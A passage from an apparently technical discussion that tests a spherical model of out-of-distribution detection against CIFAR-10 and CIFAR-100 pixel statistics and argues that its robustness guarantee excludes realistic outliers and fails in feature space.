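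Real images don't meet the last assumption, at least when distance is measured in pixel space. Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25. With $\gamma=3$ and a budget of 8/255, an OOD input would have to start at least 16.3 from the average image, while typical CIFAR-10 images are about 13.9 away. A plain grey square is much closer than that, so it is accepted by the sphere. Even uniform random noise is only about 16 away. CIFAR-100 photographs are similar to CIFAR-10 ones in brightness and contrast, and so in distance from the average image. Nearly all of them are therefore inside the ball, where the proposition gives no guarantee.

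The spherical model fits the observation that detectors fail most on outliers resembling the known classes, but only because its guarantee excludes such outliers. It doesn't explain ATOM's collapse on house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 classes. A spherical detector's score changes steadily with distance from the centre, so it has no flat regions where an attack can get stuck. The networks that Meinke and colleagues broke probably had such regions, and a model without them can't predict the difference between the original test results and the later ones.

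The assumptions may be more realistic for a network's internal features, where images of one class can form compact clusters. But the step of the proof that limits the attacker then fails, because a tiny change in pixels can move the features a long way. Repairing it would require a proven limit on how far the features can move, which interval bounds can provide only for small networks trained with them.
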